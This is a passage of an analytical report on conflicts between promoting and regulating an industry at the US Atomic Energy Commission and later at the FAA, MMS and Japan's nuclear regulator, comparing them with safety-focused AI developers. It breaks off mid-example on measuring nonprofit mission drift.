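Harold Price, a government lawyer, led the regulatory staff from its beginning. Until 1961 he reported to the AEC's general manager, who also directed the development programs. The commissioners then had Price report directly to them, and in 1963 his staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters. The new reporting line amounted to functional separation within one agency, but Price and the reactor developers still answered to the same five commissioners, who set budgets and made the final decisions on licenses.

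Price's staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971, out of roughly 7,000 employees at the AEC. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. According to Walker, other offices saw an advantage in keeping the regulators isolated, few and overworked. The regulators' backlog grew as reactor orders increased, and by 1970 they needed more than eighteen months on average to process a construction permit application.

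The AEC tried to make its safety decisions more independent. From 1962, a board of two technical experts and a hearing examiner considered each construction permit in public. The AEC also restricted private discussions of licensing cases between its regulatory staff, the boards and the commissioners. But it came under pressure to simplify the process. In 1965, it asked a panel made up almost entirely of nuclear companies' employees and consultants to review its procedures. The panel advised the AEC to stop the boards from making their own technical assessments, and the AEC agreed to do so in uncontested cases.

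AEC officials often discussed creating a separate regulator. In 1970, Seaborg and Price remarked that the AEC had been predicting one "in five or ten years" since 1955. Officials wanted to wait because the technology was new, qualified engineers were scarce, and two agencies would duplicate work and might quarrel. In 1968, the AEC's general counsel accepted that a separate agency would judge safety more impartially, but he feared that it would burden the AEC's own programs and create "obstacles to informal consultation". Safety-focused AI developers similarly argue that safety researchers learn more by working beside the people who build the models.

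### The unpublished accident study

Private insurers would cover only part of the damage from a major reactor accident. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. That year, WASH-740, a study by the AEC's Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. Holifield asked for an update to the study in 1964, before Congress had to decide whether to extend the act.

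For the new study, the Brookhaven scientists considered a much larger reactor. They assumed that its fuel melted, its safety equipment failed, and a large hole opened in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one early estimate was 45,000 deaths.

Nobody could say how likely this was. A consulting firm, Planning Research Corporation, looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American experience, which included no catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 500 per reactor-year, a record that good would still occur about 5% of the time:

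(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The firm could therefore be 95% confident only that the chance was no higher than 1 in 500, though it believed the real figure was lower. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, wrote that the chance might be as low as one in a billion, which is two million times smaller than the firm's upper limit, but his estimate came from expert judgment.

The AEC had created a dilemma for itself. Opponents of nuclear power would use the worst-case figures, but if the study assumed that the safety equipment worked, the damage would look so small that Congress might see no need for government insurance. Beck suggested publishing a short summary without numbers and a detailed report some months later. Industry representatives objected to publishing the details. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish, and pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities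 while asking taxpayers to insure them. In his view, the AEC was treating the risk as acceptable for city residents but too great for the companies that made and ran the reactors.

Palfrey lost the argument. In June 1965, after showing Holifield a draft, Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter saying that a major accident was very unlikely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study. Palfrey then told a critic that "no new report is in existence or contemplated", and Beck told colleagues that the update was unfinished. Neither man lost his job over the study, but both helped conceal work they had wanted to publish. The AEC released the papers only in 1973, when opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

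This was a conflict over advice to the public and lawmakers. Congress was deciding how much compensation to guarantee. The draft update put possible damage at $17 billion, about thirty times the $560 million limit that Congress extended without seeing the estimate. Walker notes that the update contained no scientific breakthrough, and its figures depended on every safeguard failing. He called the decision to suppress the draft "inept as well as ill-advised", because too many people already knew about the study for the AEC to keep it secret.

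### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at Livermore, a laboratory that the University of California ran for the AEC. In 1969, they predicted 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if every American received the permitted annual dose of 0.17 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. They called for a limit at least ten times lower.

AEC scientists had serious objections. Gofman and Tamplin had estimated the harm from small doses by extrapolating from large ones, and there was evidence that the same amount of radiation did less damage when spread over time. The limit also applied at the edge of a nuclear plant, so the whole population would never receive such a dose. Twenty-nine radiation experts signed a petition defending the existing standards. Tamplin also made mistakes, including a claim that the standards assumed some level of radiation was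 completely safe.

While the AEC publicly rejected proposals to cut the limits, its own regulatory staff was privately proposing even deeper cuts. Other AEC officials opposed the staff's plan, and the Joint Committee blocked it in early 1970.

The commissioners considered making scientists clear their public statements with the AEC, but decided to let other experts criticize Gofman and Tamplin instead. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, nevertheless pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper that called for a halt to new reactors. The laboratory later took away most of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman lost his AEC funding for cancer research and returned to Berkeley. Gofman and Tamplin saw this as retaliation, but the AEC denied it.

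In 1971, the AEC proposed that new reactors keep public exposure to about a hundredth of the old limits. The next year, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the existing guideline was unnecessarily high and estimated that exposing everyone to that level would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year. Gofman and Tamplin had counted cancer cases rather than deaths, so their original estimate was not very different.

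The dispute is an example of the conflict of interest in judging one's own work. The AEC set radiation limits for an industry it promoted, and it paid many of the scientists who could say whether those limits were safe. It funded two forceful critics and at first let them speak, but its response to their criticism made it hard for outsiders to distinguish its sound scientific objections from self-defense.

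### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, gave the AEC another reason to slow down by requiring federal agencies to consider environmental damage before making major decisions. But the AEC wanted to avoid delaying power plants it considered urgent, so it wrote rules that required its licensing boards to consider such damage only if someone raised it. Under these rules, the AEC also postponed considering non-nuclear effects, such as hot water discharged into rivers, and largely accepted other agencies' judgments on water quality.

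Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC. In July 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to examine environmental effects itself, at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected. The court also ruled that fear of a power shortage did not excuse the AEC from this duty.

Judges outside the AEC settled this conflict over timing. James Schlesinger, an economist who became chairman the next month, chose not to appeal. He told nuclear executives that the AEC's job was to serve the public, not to fight the industry's battles. The new reviews delayed dozens of plants. Although a court had just taken away the easier option, Schlesinger's choice is evidence that a leader can change an agency's priorities while it still has a dual mandate.

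### Emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency cooling system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By 1966, regulators had realized that molten fuel from the large new reactors might break through the containment building. They now depended on emergency cooling to prevent a disaster, but had little evidence about how well it would work.

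The main test program, LOFT, was years behind schedule because of poor management by a contractor, a design change, strict quality standards and tight budgets. Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, controlled the money for safety research and was also responsible for the breeder reactor, which would produce more fuel than it used. The commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted the breeder quickly. Shaw cut annual spending on the safety of ordinary reactors from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, and spent more on the safety of breeders.

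Both the regulatory staff and the outside safety panel asked for research on reactors that could withstand melting fuel if emergency cooling failed, but Shaw's division ignored them. Price's staff also had trouble getting basic information from Shaw about the costs and schedules of research. The AEC had defended combining its duties partly by arguing that regulators needed to be close to research, but being in the same agency gave regulators little influence over that research.

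In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model reactor with a core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the computer programs engineers used to predict that a real system would work. It did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model had only one cooling loop and commercial reactors had two to four.

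Stephen Hanauer, who led the regulatory staff's investigation, then learned that the researchers had dismantled the model and had no money to rebuild it. Eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. For years, budget officials had questioned the need for more safety research when the AEC was already licensing reactors. Critics now objected that the agency was issuing licenses before the research was finished.

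This conflict was mainly over resources, but it soon extended to timing and advice. The AEC kept the test results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, until two committee members heard about them in Idaho. In June 1971, it issued interim safety rules before Hanauer's group had finished its work. Walker concluded that the AEC's reasons were mainly political, and that it wanted to avoid licensing delays, prepare for congressional hearings and protect support for the breeder.

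The interim rules did not allow the metal tubes around the fuel to get hotter than 2,300°F in an accident. Experiments at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory had found that the tubes could become brittle after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F, or after two minutes at 2,500°F. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, told the AEC that his staff doubted the rules. The regulatory staff thought the rules left enough margin for safety until better evidence arrived.

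The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, challenged the rules. In December 1971, a licensing board said it did not know enough about emergency cooling to license a reactor at Indian Point, near New York City. The next month, the AEC opened national hearings, which continued on and off until July 1973. Under questioning, AEC scientists described doubts they had previously expressed in private. Two regulatory staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the interim rules came out that the computer predictions were too uncertain for licensing decisions. The hearings fit Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates, since opponents of the reactors had a reason to look for evidence that the AEC's managers had not wanted to discuss.

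At the end of 1973, the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, lost his position around the same time after years of disagreement over safety and the breeder. He later recalled Holifield telling him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Dixy Lee Ray, who became AEC chairman in 1973, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. According to Walker, the technical problems with emergency cooling eventually proved solvable, given time and money.

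### Why Congress split the AEC

By 1973, many people wanted separate agencies, and Congress also had reason to reorganize the AEC because research on coal, oil, solar and nuclear energy was scattered across the government. The Arab oil embargo that October made energy an emergency. President Richard Nixon's 1971 plan would have given a new department control of the AEC's research policy and funding but otherwise left the AEC intact. His 1973 plan put most federal energy research into a new agency built around the AEC's laboratories and gave the AEC's regulatory work to another agency.

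The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the resulting bill, began with energy research and the goal of making the country self-sufficient in energy. It described separating the AEC's duties as an additional purpose, in response to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between them. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a set of papers advising President Gerald Ford to sign the bill, likewise put consolidating research first, and called separation "a reform long sought by many groups". Holifield, who had championed the AEC for decades, sponsored the bill in the House.

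Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the AEC's two successors began work the following January. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, started with a budget of $4.2 billion and about 7,100 employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about $140 million and 1,900 employees. Evidence of the AEC's conflicts of interest had been accumulating for almost twenty years, but Congress split the agency only when doing so also helped it reorganize energy research.

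### What separation changed

The NRC gained its own research office, so its staff no longer had to ask reactor developers to pay for safety experiments. In a 2014 account of the breakup, the NRC also cited its bipartisan commission and its staff's greater independence in making decisions. It said the industry and antinuclear activists both welcomed the new agency, for different reasons.

An early test for the NRC was a study of reactor accident risks that the AEC had commissioned from the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen in 1972. The NRC published the final version in 1975, with a summary that presented the risks as extremely small. After members of Congress questioned it, the NRC appointed outside reviewers, who found that the study understated the uncertainty. In January 1979, the NRC publicly withdrew its endorsement of the summary, whereas the AEC had concealed an embarrassing accident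 study in 1965.

Other AEC habits survived at the NRC, partly because it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licenses. In 1972, Hanauer had recommended that the AEC stop approving a type of small containment building that relied on water to absorb steam. Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague, found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy could mean the end of nuclear power. Hendrie was chairman of the NRC in 1979, when its worst accident happened at Three Mile Island.

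On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The emergency system started, but the operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced its flow. About half of the core melted, according to the NRC, although no major release of dangerous radiation followed. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate.

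The Kemeny Commission found that the main problems were with people and organizations, not equipment. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and given too little attention to small failures and to how operators would respond. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut off emergency cooling, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The commission also found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude persisted at the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power, and the NRC began to focus much more on operator training, emergency planning and accidents that start with small failures.

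The accident shows that removing a conflicting duty was not enough to produce a good regulator within four years. The NRC's staff still had to learn what to look for, and to stop assuming that the reactors they had licensed were safe enough. The accident does not show that separation failed, since nobody knows how a surviving AEC would have regulated the plant.

### Promotion returns to the regulator's mission

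Since 2024, the US government has partly reversed the change. In the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024, Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a new statement that describes its work as "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

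President Donald Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. He ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation, decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC listed work under the order, along with critical health and safety functions, among the activities that would continue.

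Supporters argue that a regulator with only a safety mission is biased toward caution, because it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit when a safe nuclear plant replaces a coal plant, whose air pollution also kills people. Trump complained in his order that only two of the reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. On this view, the NRC should count the harm from delay as well as from accidents.

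Opponents reply that nuclear power already has a promoter in the government. The Department of Energy (2025) says its job includes research to keep nuclear energy available as an option. Licensing is also only one reason for the shortage of new reactors. The two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, mostly because of problems that arose after the NRC had approved them. Fixed deadlines could recreate the pressure that led the AEC to issue its emergency cooling rules early. Critics also worry about the NRC's independence because Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

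The main danger is that a president who wants many new reactors now has more influence over how the NRC judges them. The changes do not recreate the AEC, since the NRC still does not develop reactors and weighing benefits is a normal part of regulation.

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

The AEC's safety staff were formally separate from the people building reactors, but the same leaders controlled both groups' budgets and wanted the technology to succeed, as they do at a safety-focused AI developer. The AEC had no shareholders or commercial rivals, yet it cut safety research and concealed an unwelcome study. Making a developer a nonprofit, or protecting it from competition, might therefore reduce these conflicts of interest without removing them.

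The AEC differed from an AI developer most in its legal power. It mostly judged reactors that companies wanted to build, and it could refuse them a license. An AI developer mainly judges its own models and has no authority over its competitors. The AEC's own facilities are a closer parallel. Congress exempted the AEC's weapons plants from licensing, and Price could advise on the safety of AEC-owned reactors but could not enforce his advice. The Department of Energy is still cleaning up contamination from the weapons program, although wartime haste and Cold War secrecy also contributed to it.

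As a public agency, the AEC also faced outside scrutiny that a company can more easily avoid. Opponents questioned its scientists in public hearings, judges overturned its rules, and it released the WASH-740 papers under threat of a lawsuit. Much of what historians know about its failures comes from government records, whereas a private developer can have the same disagreements without leaving any public record.

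However, an AI developer has more freedom to correct itself than the AEC, which could not give up either of its main duties without a new law. A developer's directors can delay a model, slow capability research or hire an outside body to decide whether a release is safe. They can also reverse these decisions, unless they have given someone else the power to stop them.

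## Other regulators that also promoted their industry

The AEC built nuclear weapons, worked partly in secret and answered to a single friendly committee in Congress, so it may be a poor guide to more ordinary regulators. A promotional regulator is a public agency that both regulates an industry and is responsible for helping it grow. Later examples come from commercial aviation, offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power. The aviation and oil regulators had both duties, and the Japanese nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry that did. In each case, the government tried to separate the duties after a disaster.

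### The Federal Aviation Administration

In 1958, Congress told what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote civil aviation and regulate its safety, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A contractor had loaded old oxygen generators, which become extremely hot when they go off, into a cargo hold without smoke detectors or fire-suppression equipment. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, had asked the FAA years earlier to require such equipment, but the FAA had decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. The board later listed this decision among the causes of the crash, along with failures by the contractor and the airline.

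That October, the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* made safety the FAA's highest priority and removed its duty to promote air commerce. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text said they wanted only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change the FAA's organization or functions. They also left some promotion in place. As of December 2025, the U.S. Code still required the FAA's administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics", in a section headed *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

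The reform also did nothing about the FAA's dependence on manufacturers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such a failure in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt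 undue pressure. The investigators also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own engineers.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the problem, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months after the estimate. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to do safety certification work on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

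These employees are a closer parallel to an AI developer's safety staff than the FAA's inspectors are. They understood the product and had legal authority to act for the public, but Boeing paid them and needed the plane. The FAA had lost most of its promotional duty more than twenty years earlier, so that duty cannot explain much of what went wrong. In the system's defense, US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash while manufacturers' employees did much of the FAA's checking.

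### The Minerals Management Service

The US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. MMS leased seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the money they owed the government. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency because its three missions conflicted.

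President Barack Obama's commission on the spill agreed, concluding that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, who led the commission with William Reilly, said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety, ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported. The commission also found that MMS lacked technical expertise and that its funding had stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew enormously, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research group.

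The most detailed challenge to this account is *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a dissertation by the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan, who turned it into a book of the same name in 2017. It examined whether MMS's revenue work had weakened its regulation. Critics, including the Center for Progressive Reform in *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), had objected that MMS could keep some of the industry's payments for its own budget. Carrigan found that the payments it kept were rent on areas not yet producing oil. If anything, MMS had a financial reason to refuse permission to drill, because the rent stopped when production began. Congress also fixed the amount in advance, so MMS could not increase its budget by being lenient.

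At MMS, the people who collected revenue had little contact with the people who inspected rigs. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1% in Louisiana. For engineers and investigators, the figures were 5% in Colorado and 69% in Louisiana. Only a few senior officials dealt with both kinds of work.

However, Carrigan's budget figures suggest that the offshore and revenue sides competed for money. Between 1983 and 1997, the budget for managing offshore drilling fell by 38% after inflation, and its regulatory program lost 24%. The offshore staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue staff grew from 466 to 691. Congress made these choices, partly because auditors kept finding that the government was losing revenue, so MMS's managers did not simply sacrifice safety for income.

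Leasing and safety were much harder to keep apart, because the same division of MMS did both. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff at one Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips, fishing trips and sports tickets from offshore companies until 2007. Many of the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up with the people they inspected. Carrigan accepted that leasing and safety could conflict but thought political pressure mattered more. In 1995, Congress reduced royalties on deepwater oil to encourage drilling. In 2006, it ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf within a year. MMS staff testified at 35 non-budget congressional hearings between 1998 and 2009, and Carrigan classed none of them as about regulation.

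*Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about an interview with the former director of MMS's Gulf office, similarly argues that MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. A separate safety agency would have faced the same expectations from Congress, but its director would not also have had to meet leasing targets. The evidence against combining leasing with safety is therefore stronger than the evidence against combining revenue collection with safety.

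### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the disaster was "manmade". It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity. The regulators did not make the company act. The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, meaning they served the companies they were supposed to control. It blamed this partly on NISA's place in a ministry that wanted more nuclear power, and on staff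 who moved between regulatory and promotional jobs.

Within weeks of the meltdown, Prime Minister Naoto Kan had called for separating nuclear regulation from promotion. In September 2012, the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry. A new rule restricted its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

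The new regulator has been willing to rule against the industry. In November 2024, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might run beneath it, the first such refusal under the stricter rules adopted after Fukushima. But those rules and the public's fear of another accident would probably have made even NISA more cautious, so the change can't be attributed entirely to separating regulation from promotion.

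The government's energy plans have also kept pressure on the regulator. In 2022, the economy ministry wanted to let some reactors run for more than sixty years, and its officials discussed the change privately with the regulator's staff before the commissioners considered it in public. The commissioners approved the new safety rules by four votes to one in February 2023, and one of the four in favor complained of being rushed.

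### How agencies with several purposes perform

Carrigan tested whether combining duties usually makes regulators worse, which three famous disasters cannot show. He used ratings that the White House budget office gave to almost every federal program between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programs to the agencies that ran them and averaged each agency's scores for achieving its goals, giving better-funded programs more weight. This gave each of 144 agencies a score between 0 and 100.

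Carrigan counted an agency as having several purposes if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one of another kind, such as grants or services. He also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
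|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored nine points lower on average than all other agencies. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed about the same after Carrigan controlled for an agency's funding and either its political leaning or the department it belonged to. The 15-point gap between agencies that combined regulation with other work and those that only regulated is less certain, because the second group was so small. Carrigan's averages and the spread of his scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 30 points for that gap.

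The scores are an imperfect measure. Officials in George W. Bush's administration awarded them, and agencies with a conservative reputation did better. An agency's score also depended on whether it met its goals, which may have been too strict, too lenient or easy to reach. In a review of Carrigan's book, the Cato Institute noted that a heavy-handed regulator could score well by efficiently destroying an industry.

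In agencies that combined regulation with other work, regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and the other programs 48.2, which fits poorly with the idea that these agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. Both kinds of program seem to have performed worse when an agency combined them. Unclear priorities explained part of the gap, but agencies with several purposes still did worse than others whose staff understood their goals equally well.

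Most of these 38 agencies did not promote the industries they regulated. One of them, the Internal Revenue Service, has little in common with MMS. A later article by the same author, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), is more relevant to dual mandates. It found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies, which left staff less sure of the agency's priorities. This suggests that having many tasks is less harmful than having to both help and police the same company.

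The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies systematically do badly on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes his reason: "there will be fewer rewards to agencies for any success on those goals". His explanation predicts that agencies will neglect those goals, not that they will be generally confused. Biber's reasoning applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about teachers to government.

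The US Forest Service is a standard example. It has to produce timber, which is easy to measure, and protect wildlife, soil and water, which is harder to assess. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review that draws on Biber's work, describes how the service traditionally put timber first. It recruited and trained rangers accordingly, and moved them around so that they did not become too attached to local communities. This clear priority helped rangers in remote forests make consistent decisions, but it made the service's other duties secondary.

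Biber's prediction and Carrigan's finding of equal scores may both be right. The budget office rated programs against their stated goals, so neglect of something that nobody measured could easily leave a program's score unchanged. A regulator might meet its target for the number of rig inspections even if its inspectors did not understand a new kind of well.

Biber also looked at a remedy that does not require splitting an agency. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing anything that might harm an endangered species. The Forest Service keeps both its duties, but an agency focused mainly on wildlife reviews the plans and gives an opinion.

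### Why studies of failed agencies can mislead

Investigators usually examine a regulator's structure after a disaster, so a conflict of duties can look like the cause even if regulators that had no disaster have the same conflict. In Carrigan's data, 38 of the 49 agencies that regulated anything also did other work. Three of those 49 agencies picked at random would all do other work about 46% of the time. Finding that three failed regulators also did other work is therefore weak evidence that the combination caused the failures.

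Disasters also change how people interpret what they already knew. In the 1990s, MMS won awards for cooperating with oil companies, an approach the Clinton administration encouraged across the government. After the spill, critics saw the same cooperation as a sign that the industry controlled its regulator. They may have been right, but few people in Washington had objected to it before the spill.

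Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies avoids the problem of looking only at disasters, but it could still mislead if governments combine duties when the work is especially difficult. Suppose that single-purpose agencies with easy work score 60, while agencies with difficult, closely connected tasks score 48 if one agency does everything and 40 if two agencies share the work. Lawmakers sensibly give the difficult tasks to one agency. A researcher would then find that combined agencies score 12 points lower than the others, even though splitting them would lower their scores by another 8 points.

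Carrigan thought something like this might explain part of his result, so his nine-point gap may overstate the gain from splitting an agency. The gap could also be too small, because if governments had already broken up the worst combined agencies, those that remained would make combination look better than it is.

The same problem affects comparisons of AI developers. If the people most worried about AI also choose to build the most powerful and least understood systems, their companies may have more safety problems than companies with simpler products, even if those worried people's companies are more careful. A better test would follow the same organization before and after a change in its structure. MMS allows this kind of comparison, because the government had tried separating the roles before 1982.

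### What separation costs

Before MMS existed, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised drilling and collected the revenue. An independent commission found in 1982 that the Geological Survey, whose staff were mostly scientists, was losing the government several hundred million dollars a year. Some companies took oil without reporting it. A House committee that supported creating MMS complained that dividing the work had led to "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The government combined the work in MMS to solve this, but doing so helped create another problem, which it tried to fix by splitting MMS in 2010.

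Dividing work inside an agency can cause similar problems. MMS separated its offshore staff from its revenue staff, which protected inspectors from pressure to raise revenue but also made revenue harder to collect. When oil companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the corrections on, so the revenue staff could not check whether the companies had paid enough.

Leasing and safety depended on each other even more, because staff used the same environmental studies and geological data to decide which areas to lease and how to regulate them. Salazar moved revenue collection to a separate office by October 2010, but needed another year to separate leasing from safety. His department acknowledged that the two new bureaus would still have to coordinate closely. *Clarity or collaboration*, which Carrigan published in 2017, models this as a general trade-off. In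 the model, combining conflicting missions makes priorities less clear but can still be better than separating them when the tasks need coordination.

A separate regulator may also lose information and expertise. After the 2008 financial crisis, some members of Congress wanted the Federal Reserve to stop supervising banks, because it might go easy on them to hide mistakes in its monetary policy. Ben Bernanke, its chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, replied that supervising banks gave the Federal Reserve information it needed to set interest rates and lend in a crisis. Congress let it keep supervising banks but gave consumer protection to a new bureau with its own director. Anthropic's claim that safety researchers need to work closely with frontier models rests on similar reasoning. The Federal Reserve's supervision had not prevented the crisis, however, and in both cases the benefit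 depends on whether people use what they learn.

### Problems that survived separation

Separation dealt with the most direct conflict. The person in charge of offshore safety no longer had to sell leases after MMS's breakup, and Japan's nuclear regulators, once separated, no longer worked for a minister who wanted more nuclear power. But it also matters who the new offices report to. Graham and Reilly argued that Salazar's first reorganization did not go far enough, because all its divisions still reported to the same senior official. The AEC's separate regulatory staff had the same weakness.

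Separating safety regulation from industry promotion did not give regulators the skills they lacked. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new offshore safety bureau had not corrected long-standing weaknesses in its investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement. The bureau still relied partly on procedures from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

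Separating the safety bureau from the leasing bureau also did not stop elected leaders from influencing safety rules. The safety bureau introduced stricter well-control rules in 2016, loosened them in 2019 under President Donald Trump, and tightened some of them again in 2023 under President Joe Biden. Voters may want their government to change direction in this way, but it means the safety bureau was still not independent of energy policy.

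Even a regulator with no duty to promote an industry can neglect an important danger. Carrigan and Poole describe research by Sharon Gilad on two financial regulators, the UK's Financial Services Authority and the banking supervisors at Israel's central bank. Both had to protect customers and keep banks from taking excessive risks. When politicians and the press demanded more attention to customers, the British regulator responded enthusiastically and neglected the risks that banks were taking, which left Britain more exposed to the 2008 crisis. The Israeli supervisors resisted because, unlike the British staff, they saw the soundness of banks as their main job.

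Dependence on the industry's expertise may be the hardest problem to fix. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them again every other week, arguing that this would free its own inspectors to watch the production line.

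## Studies of mission drift in nonprofits and mixed organizations

A nonprofit's directors can change much of what it does on their own, whereas Congress sets a regulator's duties. Mission drift is a lasting move away from an organization's stated purpose. Researchers have looked for it mainly in charities and in mixed organizations, which have a social purpose but also sell something. Like safety-focused AI developers, many of these organizations need outside money but say they put something else first.

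### How researchers measure drift

Researchers can look for drift by reading what organizations write about themselves. In *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014) studied whether nonprofits' funding and ties to other organizations affected which services and clients their mission statements named. Ma, Jing and Han (2021) compared nonprofits' mission statements with descriptions of their programs. They used cosine similarity, which compares texts as lists of numbers. With simple word counts, the score is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

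Suppose a shelter's mission statement mentions housing and counseling equally often, but its program description mentions only housing. Counting just those two words, the score is

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(√2 × 1) ≈ 0.71

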